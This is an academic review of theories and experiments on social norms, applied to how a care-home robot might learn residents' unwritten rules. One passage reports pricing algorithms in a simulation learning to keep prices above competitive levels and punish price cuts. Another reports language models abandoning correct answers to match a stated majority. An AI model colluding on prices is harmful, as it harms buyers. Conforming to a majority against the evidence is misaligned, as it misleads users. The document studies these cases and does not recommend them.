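In their book *Explaining Norms* (2013), the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood hold that a norm consists of attitudes that enough members of a group share and know they share, not of conduct or punishment. These attitudes include the judgement that one ought to do something, the expectation that others will do as they ought, and reactions such as blame.

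Brennan and colleagues base much of their argument on invented communities. Henderson (2014), in a book review for *Ethics*, recounts one of these, Imelda's Inn, where a group of friends regularly meets for lunch at noon. Another time or place would have done as well, so the friends are following a convention. But they loathe rules. None of them would criticise a friend who stayed away, and they would enjoy the lunch less if they thought anyone felt obliged to come. Brennan and colleagues conclude that the friends have a practice without a norm.

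The opposite case is a people the book calls the Moldovans. According to Gaus (2014), in a review also titled *Explaining Norms*, they all judge that one should not urinate in public pools, disapprove of anyone who does, and feel guilty when they do it themselves. They all do it anyway, and each mistakenly believes that the others don't. According to Brennan and colleagues, the Moldovans have a norm that nobody follows.

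Henderson points out that Bicchieri also allows for such norms, so the Moldovans' conduct alone does not refute her. They are still a problem for her definition because they seem to lack the conditional preference it requires. They already believe that the others comply and disapprove, but this does not affect what they do. The Philanthropians, another invented people, are a starker example. They judge that everyone must give half their income to feed the poor, and they disapprove of people who give less, but they have no desire to give, whatever others do. Henderson doubts that such people could exist, since it is hard to disapprove of what someone does without caring whether they do it.

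Brennan and colleagues think that the core function of norms is to make people accountable, by giving others a recognised right to determine how one behaves. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) had already argued that norms and conventions differ in kind, because conventions mainly help people coordinate, whereas norms make them answerable to one another. I find no better argument for the attitude account, because a robot that learns only regularities would miss this difference. Suppose four residents play cards at three every day, and today one of them stays in her room. A robot that knew only the pattern might fetch her or report her absence as a breach. The other three would find this intrusive, because none of them thinks she owes them a game.

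The book also separates social from moral norms by the reasons behind people's judgements. Oxford dons think port should be passed to the left partly because that is the practice at Oxford. On this view, a moral judgement never rests on what people happen to do. A robot would therefore have to learn why people hold an attitude as well as what the attitude is, since the reason shows whether the attitude would survive if the practice ended. Gaus objects that the division is too sharp. Many people think justice requires them to respect property, but only as long as others do too, and the book leaves no room for such a norm.

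Gaus also questions the method of Brennan and colleagues, who test definitions against what a competent speaker would call a norm. He would keep a model that predicts conduct well, as he thinks Bicchieri's does, even if it gives the wrong answer in a few invented cases. A designer whose robot has to anticipate what people will do has reason to agree with him, but a robot also has to know what people will resent. Among the Moldovans, a robot that had learned only from conduct might mention in public what everybody is trying to hide.

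### Norms as patterns that people complete

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) assume no built-in preferences. They model a person as an actor with something like a large language model in the head. A resident who sees the remote control works out what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what a person like her does in a situation like this, and then does it. Sanctions work as information. Telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, for example, changes what the friend considers fitting for prime ministers, even though it doesn't punish the prime minister. Leibo's earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), defined normative behaviour as behaviour that a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests.

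This theory can explain silly rules, which Bicchieri's formula could not. Residents can remember that people frowned at slippers at lunch even if the slippers harmed no one. But the theory has to start with people who already have a culture, and Leibo and colleagues accept that it explains less about where culture first came from. Their claim that newcomers will adopt a population's norms is a conjecture.

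A language-model agent already works roughly this way, but it would need precedents for "a person such as I", and a home that has never had a robot has none. Leibo and colleagues also expect norms built into the network by long practice to prevail over explicit rules when the two conflict. The models' success with reversed house rules in the LUDIUS test fits that expectation poorly.

### Definitions that look only at behaviour

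Defining norms in terms of human attitudes or beliefs makes it hard to ask whether chimpanzees or software have them. Even for people, Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, sees a problem with defining norms as rules in the mind, because it is unclear what a rule is when it is neither written nor spoken. Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, look instead for "normative regularities", socially maintained patterns of conformity within a community. A pattern is socially maintained if individuals stick to it because of how others react to conformity and breaches. Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water hole do not have a norm, because the landscape explains their behavior.

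Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, adapt this idea to AI and derive three tests from it. The first test is for regularity, which requires some behaviour to become more uniform across the group. The second is for social maintenance. The researcher removes the agents' means of affecting what is at stake for one another, and if the regularity disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it persists, it still passes if the same community maintained it earlier, as with norms that people have internalised. The third test is for multiple equilibria. The researcher runs the system many times from similar starting conditions, and the norm should differ between runs, much as different countries came to drive on different sides of the road.

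The third test excludes races, such as the competition among high-speed trading firms to react first to price changes. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, so the agents do influence one another's stakes. But the race can end only at the highest speed that technology allows. No firm can punish another for being fast, and a market of slow firms would last only until one of them invested in speed. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding.

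They contrast it with pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied in a simulated market. These algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. By Anagnou and Salge's criteria, this looks like a norm of keeping prices high. Bicchieri would presumably disagree, because the algorithms don't represent what other sellers think one ought to charge. Brennan and colleagues would presumably disagree too, because the algorithms don't disapprove of anything.

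Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to two experiments with language models. In the first, by Zhu and colleagues, the prompt listed the same wrong answer from several supposed participants and then asked the model for its own. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without seeing other answers. The model often switched to the majority's answer, especially if the majority was large or the model was uncertain. This is a regularity, but nothing in the experiment maintained it, because the other participants were lines of text that could not react. Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated regularity because human communities maintained the habit of conforming and the model acquired it from their writing.

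Such a habit could become a norm if models could reward and punish one another. Anagnou and Salge cite a study by Bito and colleagues in which models voted on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models showed social conformity, which increased when, for example, the ballot carried the voter's name or the vote would count in a performance review. The models therefore act as if others' reactions mattered, though here too the others existed only in the prompt.

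The second experiment, by Ashery and colleagues, repeatedly paired 24 language-model agents at random and had each pick a name from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The population came to share one name, and different runs produced different names. The experiment passes all three tests, but the third only weakly, because the populations favoured certain names. The result is little evidence of what the models themselves contribute to a group's behaviour, since the experimenters supplied the points and told the agents to maximise them.

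In a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, however, every population above a certain size that reached agreement settled on the same word, so above that size the convention fails the third test and counts as social scaffolding. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the pair of words. It seems odd that a convention should stop being a norm because more agents join, when each agent still chooses words in the same way.

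The third test may also exclude too much. If every care home comes to punish people who hit residents, the ban on hitting fails the test, however strictly staff enforce it. Other behavioural definitions may include too much. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, ask whether Heyes's definition, which rests on compliance, enforcement and commentary, would make fruit flies normative creatures. Female fruit flies copy one another's mate preferences, which creates local traditions. Anagnou and Salge's second test would probably exclude the flies, unless a fly that chose differently suffered for it.

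On this account, a robot has to learn what happens when somebody deviates, but it doesn't need to know what the residents believe. It could hardly run the tests itself, because no home can switch off disapproval for a week or restart its history, but it could compare places. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data on sharecropping from over 300 Indian villages, where almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones. If two similar wards likewise treat the remote control differently, the robot can't work out the rule from the building or the timetable and has to learn it separately on each ward.

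### An armchair that nobody uses

Suppose the residents all leave one armchair by the window empty. It belonged to a woman who died two years ago. Last month a new resident sat in it for a whole afternoon, and nobody frowned, spoke or moved away. The others still avoid it. Each of them would like to use the chair, and would if the others did. None of them privately thinks it matters, but each believes the others think it should be left empty.

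| Account | Is leaving the chair empty a norm? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bicchieri | Yes | The residents find out that the others do not mind |
| Hadfield and Weingast | No | The residents begin to shun people who sit there |
| Brennan and colleagues | No | The residents come to think that one ought to leave it empty, and know this of each other |
| Leibo and colleagues | No, only a convention | Disapproving of people who sit there becomes customary |
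| Anagnou and Salge | Only if the residents used to enforce it and similar homes could have settled on something else | Evidence about how the residents behaved in the past, and about other homes |

The new resident's afternoon in the chair gives a robot important evidence about whether the rule is enforced. If nobody had ever sat there, the robot could not have told an unenforced rule from a perfectly enforced one, because when a deterrent works, there are no punishments to observe. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, for example, the hairdresser never does anything the institution classifies as wrongful, so the residents never have to boycott.

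The accounts also differ on what should happen next. If fear of punishment was keeping people out of the chair, that quiet afternoon should have shown them that they can sit there without being punished, and somebody who wants the chair should soon take it. On Bicchieri's account, people will keep avoiding it until enough of them have seen others sit there or learned what others really think. For Leibo and colleagues, one afternoon is a weak precedent compared with two years of leaving the chair empty.

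## Experiments on what makes people follow a norm

The residents who avoid the armchair might be responding to what the others do, to what they think the others believe, or to what might happen if they sat down. A researcher can vary these one at a time in a laboratory.

### What others do and what others think right

*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Each divider had $10 and seven ways to split it. Before choosing, some dividers read that 60% of the dividers in a session the year before had shared roughly equally. Others read that 60% had *said* that dividers should share roughly equally. Both messages also had selfish versions, in which 60% had kept nearly as much as they could or had said that dividers should. The researchers kept all four messages true by choosing which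 earlier session to report.

The messages changed both what dividers expected of one another and how they split the money. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, estimate that when the share of others a divider expected to choose a fair split rose from 45% to 50%, her own probability of choosing one rose by about 6%. The main result of *Do the Right Thing* is that when the two kinds of expectation conflicted, expectations about other dividers' behavior predicted the choices, while expectations about what others thought right had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for the first kind.

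This result fits Bicchieri's definition only in part. Because the definition requires both expectations, it predicts that people who hear that others endorse sharing but keep the money will keep it too. But the definition also gives the normative expectation a role of its own, which the experiment did not detect. This may be because learning what others do also changes beliefs about what they approve of. According to *Nudging with Care* (Bicchieri and Dimant, 2019), people tend to infer that others approve of a behaviour when they learn that it is common, but often do not infer that it is common when they learn that others approve of it. If so, an analysis that controls for beliefs about conduct may attribute some of the influence of approval to conduct.

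Similar results exist outside money games. *Dictator Game Giving* describes a study in which adolescents ate more fruit after hearing how much their peers ate. Hearing how much their peers thought they *ought* to eat did not make them eat more, and it lowered the amount they said they intended to eat. If colleagues tell a newcomer that everyone knocks before entering, but the newcomer sees them walk straight in, the newcomer will probably stop knocking.

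### Paying people to guess what others think

People who answer questions about their own community may want to make it look good, or may not think very hard. In Bicchieri's method, the researcher first asks one group what they personally think is right, then pays other people for accurate guesses of those answers.

Bicchieri and Alex Chavez used a version of the ultimatum game to measure what players considered fair and what they expected of each other. The proposer could offer $5 each, take $8 and leave $2, or let a coin decide between those two splits. Responders marked which options they considered fair, and proposers earned $1 for each correct guess about how many had marked an option. Responders also earned $1 for each correct guess about what proposers would choose.

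| | $5 each | $8 and $2 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers who chose it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Responders' average guess | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Responders who considered it fair | 100% | 22% | 52% |
| Proposers' average guess | 100% | 10% | 79% |

Proposers greatly overestimated how many responders considered the coin flip fair. Those who expected more approval for it were more likely to choose it. But the coin flip also earned the proposer $6.50 on average, compared with $5 for the equal split, so some proposers may have believed it was fair because that belief suited them. Only an experiment that changes the belief, like Bicchieri and Xiao's, can show whether the belief influences the choice or just justifies it.

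The questions in the two steps have to match. In an example from Bicchieri and colleagues on child marriage, a researcher asks fathers whether it is good that some girls marry before 18, and then asks what neighbours believe about a father's *duty* to marry off his daughters as soon as possible. The researcher cannot tell from the answers whether anyone is wrong about the neighbours. They also suggest rewarding a correct guess with a pound of dried figs where organisations are reluctant to pay cash.

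Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's method needs only one step. Participants read about a situation, rate how socially appropriate each possible action is, and earn money if their rating matches someone else's. *On the stability of norms and norm-following propensity* used it with adolescents in Northern Ireland and Bogotá. In Northern Ireland, they rated eleven ways of dividing £10 on a scale from "extremely socially inappropriate" to "extremely socially appropriate". A participant's own opinion earns nothing unless others share it, so participants do best by reporting what people in general would say. The method is quick, but it cannot show whether people are wrong about each other's views. In the common room where eight of ten residents are secretly tired of the quiz show, the ratings would show a strong norm but not that most residents are bored.

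To evaluate an AI model with the two-step method, someone could ask residents what they think about changing the channel and what they think the others think, then score the model on how well it predicts both sets of answers. In Krupka and Weber's game, the model would have to match the residents' ratings rather than those of another copy of itself, because two copies could match each other perfectly without any information about the home.

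People's own standards also affect their behavior, alongside shared expectations. In *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, Bašić and Verrina (2020) asked people to rate actions in four games twice, once by society's standards and once by their own. About four weeks later, the same people played the games. Both ratings helped to predict what they did, as did the money at stake. When other people could see the choices, society's standards carried more weight overall, though the increase was significant in only two of the four games individually. The weight of people's own standards did not change.

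### Waiting at a red light for no reason

In dictator and ultimatum games, each choice affects someone else's earnings, so people may share out of kindness. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, removed that motive in most of their experiments. The experiments had 14,034 participants in total, mainly American online workers. Each participant sat alone at a screen and moved a circle to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit every second. The light took 12 seconds to turn green. The researchers told participants that the rule was to wait for green, but also that they would earn most by finishing as fast as possible. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it did not harm anyone.

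Waiting at the traffic light cost participants between 50 and 60 cents. Of the 4,970 people who went straight into the task, 70% waited. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by not waiting, and 58% of them waited. In an abstract version with a cross and a grey area instead of a traffic light, 60% waited, so habits from real roads probably do not explain why people waited.

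People had social expectations about even this rule. Gächter and colleagues paid people to guess how many participants would wait at the light. The guessers had never done the task themselves, but their median guess of 60% was about right. In another group, 90% said that most people would consider jumping the light at least somewhat inappropriate.

To find out how much these expectations matter, the researchers asked two more groups of about 160 people each to choose whether to wait at the light in five scenarios. For one group, the scenarios varied in how many others disapproved of jumping the light. As that share rose from the lowest fifth to the highest, the proportion of participants who waited rose from 35% to 56%. For the other group, the scenarios varied in how many others waited, and the proportion of participants who waited rose with that share from 28.5% to 56%.

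About a fifth of the people in each group waited in every scenario, and about three in ten began to wait once enough others waited or disapproved. Roughly a third never waited. The rest answered erratically, without becoming steadily more willing to wait as more others waited or disapproved. Their answers make the 35% figure harder to interpret, because people who always waited account for only 19 of those 35 percentage points. The other 16 must have come from people with erratic answers, some of whom may have been confused or indifferent.

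Nichols had argued that some people want to follow a norm even when they do not expect others to, and about a fifth of these participants behaved that way. Gächter and colleagues attribute this to an intrinsic respect for rules. They accept that it could also be obedience to the experimenter, who announced the rule, but do not see this as a flaw, because rules by their nature require something of people. That is a good answer for laws and orders, but it is less convincing for the armchair, since nobody in charge ever told the residents to leave it empty.

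In another experiment, participants repeated the task while watching between one and six other circles, which moved as earlier participants had moved them. With no peers to watch, 77% waited the second time. Watching only people who waited made no significant difference. In groups of two or more, one person jumping the light lowered the share who waited by about eight percentage points, and when all six jumped, 55% still waited. A separate test showed that watching people break the rule also made breaking it seem less inappropriate. Bicchieri and Dimant describe this effect, in which people infer what others approve of from what they do. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) used a different task and also found that violations led to more violations.

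Gächter and colleagues then added other reasons to wait, one on top of another.

| Consequence of jumping the light | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The Red Cross loses a $1 donation | 61% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings from the task | 62% |
| The same, but with a 90% chance | 78% |

An agent that cared only about its expected earnings would jump the light in the first three conditions and wait in the fourth. But more than half of the people waited in the first three conditions, and 22% jumped the light in the fourth. A robot that predicted residents' behaviour from penalties alone would therefore underestimate compliance in some cases and overestimate it in others. It would also miss that a weak penalty added almost nothing to existing compliance.

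### Punishment with and without an explanation

Everyone in these experiments knew the rule. People who have to infer a rule from being punished face the same credit assignment problem that the care robot had with the sigh. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) tested whether it helps to state the rule as well as punish.

Participants played in groups of four for thirty rounds, with twelve groups in each of three conditions. In every round, each member chose how many tokens, up to 20, to contribute to a common pool. The groups could neither punish nor communicate in the first ten rounds or the last ten. In the middle ten, members of groups in one condition could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. In the second condition, they could send a message stating how much one should contribute and picking one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was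 what one should do, or there would be consequences. In the third, they could do both.

| Average contribution | Punishment only | Message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–10 | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| Rounds 16–20 | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| Rounds 21–30 | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

Groups with both tools contributed the most and punished far less. Their members sent an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 in the groups that could only punish. Since punishment destroys money, the groups with both tools earned 31% more than the punishment-only groups over the middle ten rounds.

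The average contributions in rounds 16–20 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the punishment-only groups happened to start lower. Those groups rose by 4.4 tokens from their starting level, and the groups with both tools rose by 6.2. A test across all three conditions gave a p-value of 0.07, which is weak evidence of a difference. The last ten rounds provide stronger evidence, because only the groups that had used both tools stayed above their starting level after the tools were removed. But this result may depend on the design. Andrighetto and colleagues cite an experiment by Janssen and colleagues in which people could talk more freely, and cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment.

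A member who loses 3 units knows that somebody objects, but she needs the message to learn how much that person wanted her to contribute. Similarly, a robot in a care home could learn what to do instead if a resident who objected also said, "Please go round behind the chairs."

### Learning how a group punishes

Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, studied whether people pick up their group's way of reacting to norm violations, which researchers call a metanorm. They asked 314 people in Quebec what they would do if they saw various breaches, such as a parent swearing in a daycare centre. Participants could choose to do nothing, speak badly of the person to someone else, avoid the person in future, or make a derogatory remark to them.

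Participants first answered questions about 17 norm breaches. They then guessed how strangers had reacted to 22 other breaches, and saw the real reaction after each guess. The researchers had selected these reactions so that 15 of the 22 showed the same type of punishment. Afterwards, the participants answered the questions about the original 17 breaches again.

Participants who had seen mostly gossip became more likely to choose it, with the estimated probability rising from 2.6% to 6.0%, while in the other two conditions it rose by about one percentage point. The effects for avoidance and confrontation were smaller, and each was significantly larger than in only one of the two comparison conditions. Participants had not seen reactions to the original 17 breaches, so they must have generalised from other cases. Their overall ratings of how inappropriate the breaches were did not change,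 so they seem to have learned how people react without changing their minds about what is wrong.

These are small shifts in hypothetical choices, and 293 of the participants were women. The answers people gave before watching anyone may matter more for an agent that learns from sanctions. On average, they chose to do nothing 73% of the time, gossip 12%, avoid the offender 5% and confront the offender 10%. An offender would notice a confrontation, might eventually notice being avoided, and would probably never hear the gossip. If residents behaved like this, a robot alone with one of them would get a clear reaction to about one breach in ten. In the earlier example of the robot that blocks the television, the direct route earned 3 points more than the detour, so at that rate the penalty for each sanction would have to exceed 30 points before the robot learned to take the detour.

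### Children who copy useless steps

Children learn many local practices by copying adults, and they often copy steps that do nothing. In a typical experiment, an adult performs an unnecessary action, such as tapping the lid of a box, before taking a toy out of it. Many children tap the lid too. Researchers have since looked for this over-imitation in language models.

Keupp and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, found that preschool children copy useless actions selectively, and do so less when copying involves a material loss. This counts against the idea that children copy whatever they see, but it doesn't settle why they copy at all. A child who taps a box before opening it might think that tapping helps to open it, or that tapping is how people here do it, and a large enough loss could deter her in either case.

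A robot could use a similar rule of thumb, copying an unexplained step when it takes only a second or two and looking for better evidence when the step is more demanding. This approach would sometimes fail, because norms can also require large sacrifices. More than half of the adults at the red light gave up about half of their possible earnings to follow a rule with no purpose.

### From the laboratory to the common room

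These experiments are much better at showing that a change in expectations changes behaviour than at showing how strong a norm is in a particular community. Jiménez-Buedo (2026) argues in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* that such games are useful for testing hypotheses but do not measure a well-defined quantity, such as generosity or sensitivity to norms. One of her examples is the Machiguenga of Peru, who proposed less equal splits than Western players and rejected unfair offers less often. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used detailed fieldwork to explain this by how they understood the game, given their limited experience of markets. The offers alone would not have shown whether the Machiguenga cared less about fairness or saw the game differently.

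By the same reasoning, the share of residents who would obey a pointless rule may differ from the 58% of online workers who did. Gächter and colleagues limit their figures to their own setting. Most of their participants acted alone, and none had to see the others in daily life. The groups in *Punish and Voice* are closer to a community, since the same four people dealt with each other for thirty rounds, but they had no shared past and knew when the game would end.

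Experimenters also choose whose conduct and opinions participants hear about, but in a real community a researcher has to find out which people influence others. Bicchieri and colleagues were surprised to find that people's decisions about sanitation in India depended on family and close friends but not on neighbours. Bicchieri and Dimant therefore conclude that telling people what their neighbours did would have had little effect. In a care home, residents might ignore what the nurses do with the remote control and watch what one respected resident does.

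When researchers cannot ethically change people's expectations, they can use short invented stories as a partial substitute for an experiment. In their article on child marriage, Bicchieri and colleagues propose telling respondents about a Mr Badji, whose 15-year-old daughter has received a good offer of marriage while still at school. In one version, most girls in his village marry before 16, and in another, most finish school first. Respondents predict what he will do, and the difference between their answers to the two versions indicates how much other people's conduct matters to them. A researcher in a care home could tell a similar story about whether a new resident will sit in an empty armchair. This method assumes that respondents imagine themselves in the character's place, so the researcher would still need to watch who sits in the chair.

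## Models and simulations of why pointless rules can help

In experiments by Gächter and colleagues, most people gave up money to obey a red light, even though obeying it helped nobody. Real groups also spend effort enforcing such rules. If residents didn't scold a neighbour for wearing slippers to lunch, they would avoid a quarrel and the neighbour would be more comfortable. It is therefore puzzling that pointless rules are so common. Two simulations suggest how these rules could be worth the effort. They may help group members find out whether others still enforce rules at all, or they may give members practice at enforcing rules.

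### What makes a rule silly

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if following it brings other people a direct material benefit. Speed limits are important in this sense because they make accidents less likely. Following a silly rule brings no such benefit to anyone else. If somebody goes out without a required head covering, onlookers may take offence and punish the breach, but the bare head does them no material harm.

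Calling a rule pointless describes its material effects, not how much people care about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they took 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. But the Awá associate making fire with masculinity and divinity, and bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors. Most men's arrows are at most 1.7 metres long, but one man makes his 2.3 metres long and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

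A machine that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly well would skip much of the smoking and so break the Awá's rules. A step's uselessness is one clue that a rule requires it, since lifelong arrow makers presumably know that a cold arrow works, but the mockery is better evidence.

### Pointless rules as a source of information

The model in *Legible Normativity* builds on Hadfield and Weingast's account, in which members of a group deter rule-breaking by punishing it together. This works only while enough members are willing to punish, and nobody can see directly how many are. Suppose the permanent residents of a care home keep their biscuits in a shared kitchen, and guests on short stays sometimes take some. The home has an important rule against taking other people's biscuits and a silly rule against wearing slippers at lunch.

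Each interaction in the model involves an outsider who might break a rule and two randomly chosen members, a potential victim and a bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish a breach when they are the bystander, and the rest never do. Punishers lose a small amount, c, in every interaction by showing that they are punishers. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way.

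Members know all the rules, but they don't know what share of the group are punishers. Before each interaction they can stay or quit, and quitting gives them a payoff of 0 from then on. A resident could quit by keeping her biscuits in her own room. If signalling doesn't reduce her payoff, she does better by staying when more than half of the others are punishers. Once she quits, she learns nothing more about them, so she never has a reason to come back.

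The density, d, is the share of interactions that fall under silly rules. These interactions come on top of the important ones and do not replace them. To keep the comparison fair, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adjust the discount factor γ, which measures how much a member values the next interaction relative to the present one:

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and no silly rules, all interactions are important, and present and future ones have a total weight of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With d at 0.9, γ_d is 0.99 and the total weight is 100, but only a tenth of the interactions are important, so the important ones again have a total weight of 10. In effect, members of the group with silly rules have ten interactions in the time that members of the group without them have one. The adjustment from γ to γ_d assumes that silly rules take no time away from anything important.

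A member's belief about the others works like a running tally of punishers and non-punishers, and her estimate is the punishers' share of it. A resident who has lived in the home for years might have a tally of 30 to 20, which gives an estimate of 0.6. If she then meets a bystander who will not punish, the estimate falls only to 30/51, or 0.59. If many residents have recently moved out and she no longer trusts her experience, her tally might be 1.2 to 0.8. That also gives 0.6, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and by that estimate alone she should take her biscuits back to her room.

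If she had first met ten bystanders, six of them punishers, her tally would be 7.2 to 4.8. Her estimate would still be 0.6, but meeting another non-punisher would lower it only to 0.55. When 60% of the group are punishers, a shaken resident has a 40% chance of an estimate below one half after one encounter, but only about a one in six chance after ten.

Silly rules also reduce the expected loss from each extra encounter. A resident whose estimate is 0.4 expects to lose 0.2 each time she is the victim under an important rule. She is the victim half the time, so her expected loss from another important interaction is 0.1. When nine interactions in ten are silly, her expected loss from another interaction is only 0.01, plus any loss from signalling, so she can watch for longer before she decides.

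If signalling does not reduce members' payoffs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the share of punishers stops mattering as the density d approaches 1. In their proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides permanently whether to remain. At a density of 0.99 she stays for 10 interactions, of which 0.1 are important on average. At 0.9999 she stays for 100, of which 0.01 are important. As density rises, she sees more of the group and risks less, and in the limit she does as well as someone who knew the share of punishers from the start.

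### When silly rules helped the simulated groups

Signalling does cost something in the simulations. Each group started with 100 members, and the researchers ran 1,000 groups in each setting.

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Members' starting tally | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 30 to 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling gets more expensive |
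| False scare | 60% | 1.2 to 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, more groups survive and they keep more members |
| Real shortage of punishers | 40% | 1.2 to 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner |

Members of a stable group already know what silly rules could teach them, so the rules only lower their payoffs. When 60% of bystanders punish, an important interaction is worth 0.1 to a member on average. If each signal reduces her payoff by 0.02, a punisher in a group without silly rules keeps 0.08. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, she signals ten times for every important interaction and loses 0.2, so she is better off leaving. In simulations with the same loss per signal, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

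After a false scare, about 75% of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, each long enough for one important interaction per member. The scare still halved the membership of these surviving groups, to an average of 50. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. The survival rates somewhat overstate how well every group did, because a group counted as surviving as long as two members remained.

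When punishers were scarce, members still began with an estimate of 0.6, and those in high-density groups discovered their mistake within a few time steps and left. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this adaptability because the group no longer protected anyone. The term seems fair when people can leave without being worse off, as they can in the model. But someone who depends on the group for food or care would be worse off, and a quick collapse might hurt her more than a slow one.

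All these results depend on each member punishing either every kind of breach or none. Suppose instead that 80% of residents object to slippers but only 40% would confront a biscuit thief. If nine interactions in ten concern slippers, a resident who keeps one tally will settle on an estimate of 0.76 and keep losing biscuits in a group that does not defend them. Silly rules would then make her more confident in a false estimate. The model also gives every group its rules from the start, so it does not explain how a group comes to have many silly ones.

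### Pointless rules as practice

In the 2018 model, everyone knows how to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train agents that had to learn this from scratch. Each agent had its own neural network, saw only the coloured pixels around it, and began by acting at random.

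The agents lived in a small two-dimensional world with berries of 24 colours, and they earned 4 points for each berry they ate. Berries grew back so quickly that agents hardly competed for them. Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point for each further berry. By then it had eaten many other berries and met other agents, so it could not easily connect the loss with the pink berry, which made this a hard case of the credit assignment problem.

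Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some worlds, eating a certain berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, a mark that only the other agents could see. Hitting a marked agent removed the mark and earned the punisher 35 points, or 15 after subtracting the 20 for firing. Each such hit lowered the group's total by 20 points, the value of five berries. To make up for that loss, a punishment had to prevent an agent from eating about seven berries while poisoned.

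Köster and colleagues compared a condition with no taboo, one with a taboo on only the poisonous berry, and one with an additional taboo on a harmless berry. They call the taboo on the poisonous berry an important rule and the taboo on the harmless one a silly rule. This differs slightly from the 2018 definition, under which the poison taboo would also be silly because it protects only the agent that obeys it. They instead classify a rule by whether it directly affects anyone's welfare, including that of the person who follows it.

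### From enforcing to complying

Agents in populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. Agents in populations with either set of taboos did learn, because a punishment soon after the bite is much easier to connect with the berry than a loss a hundred steps later. Once the early learning was over, the populations with taboos earned more total reward than those without, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishing.

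Agents first learned not to fire at unmarked targets, since doing so took points from both sides. They then got better at hitting marked ones, so punishments of marked agents rose. Only after that did the agents eat fewer taboo berries, and punishments fell because there were fewer violations. This order makes sense given the payoffs. An agent gains 4 points from a taboo berry and loses 35 when punished, so eating the berry is a net loss only if others punish it more than about 11% of the time. Until the others can hit marked agents reliably, an agent has little experience from which to learn to avoid the berries.

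With a second taboo, agents had more marked agents to practise punishing. Early in training, agents in these populations ate more taboo berries and punished more often than agents with only the poison taboo. Later, they spent less time poisoned and ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though two kinds of berry were taboo in their world.

Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing a taboo and complying with it. An agent chases and hits an offender in the same way whatever the offence, so practice enforcing the harmless-berry taboo also improves enforcement of the poison taboo. Compliance does not transfer, because an agent has to learn separately which colours to avoid.

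To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers copied them at 20 points in training and put each copy in a room that was empty except for a berry or a marked agent. The copies did not learn during these tests, and the researchers timed how long each took, up to 30 steps, to eat the berry or fire at the agent. Agents from populations with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked agent more readily. Because each copy was tested apart from its population, the other agents' behaviour at that moment could not explain the difference.

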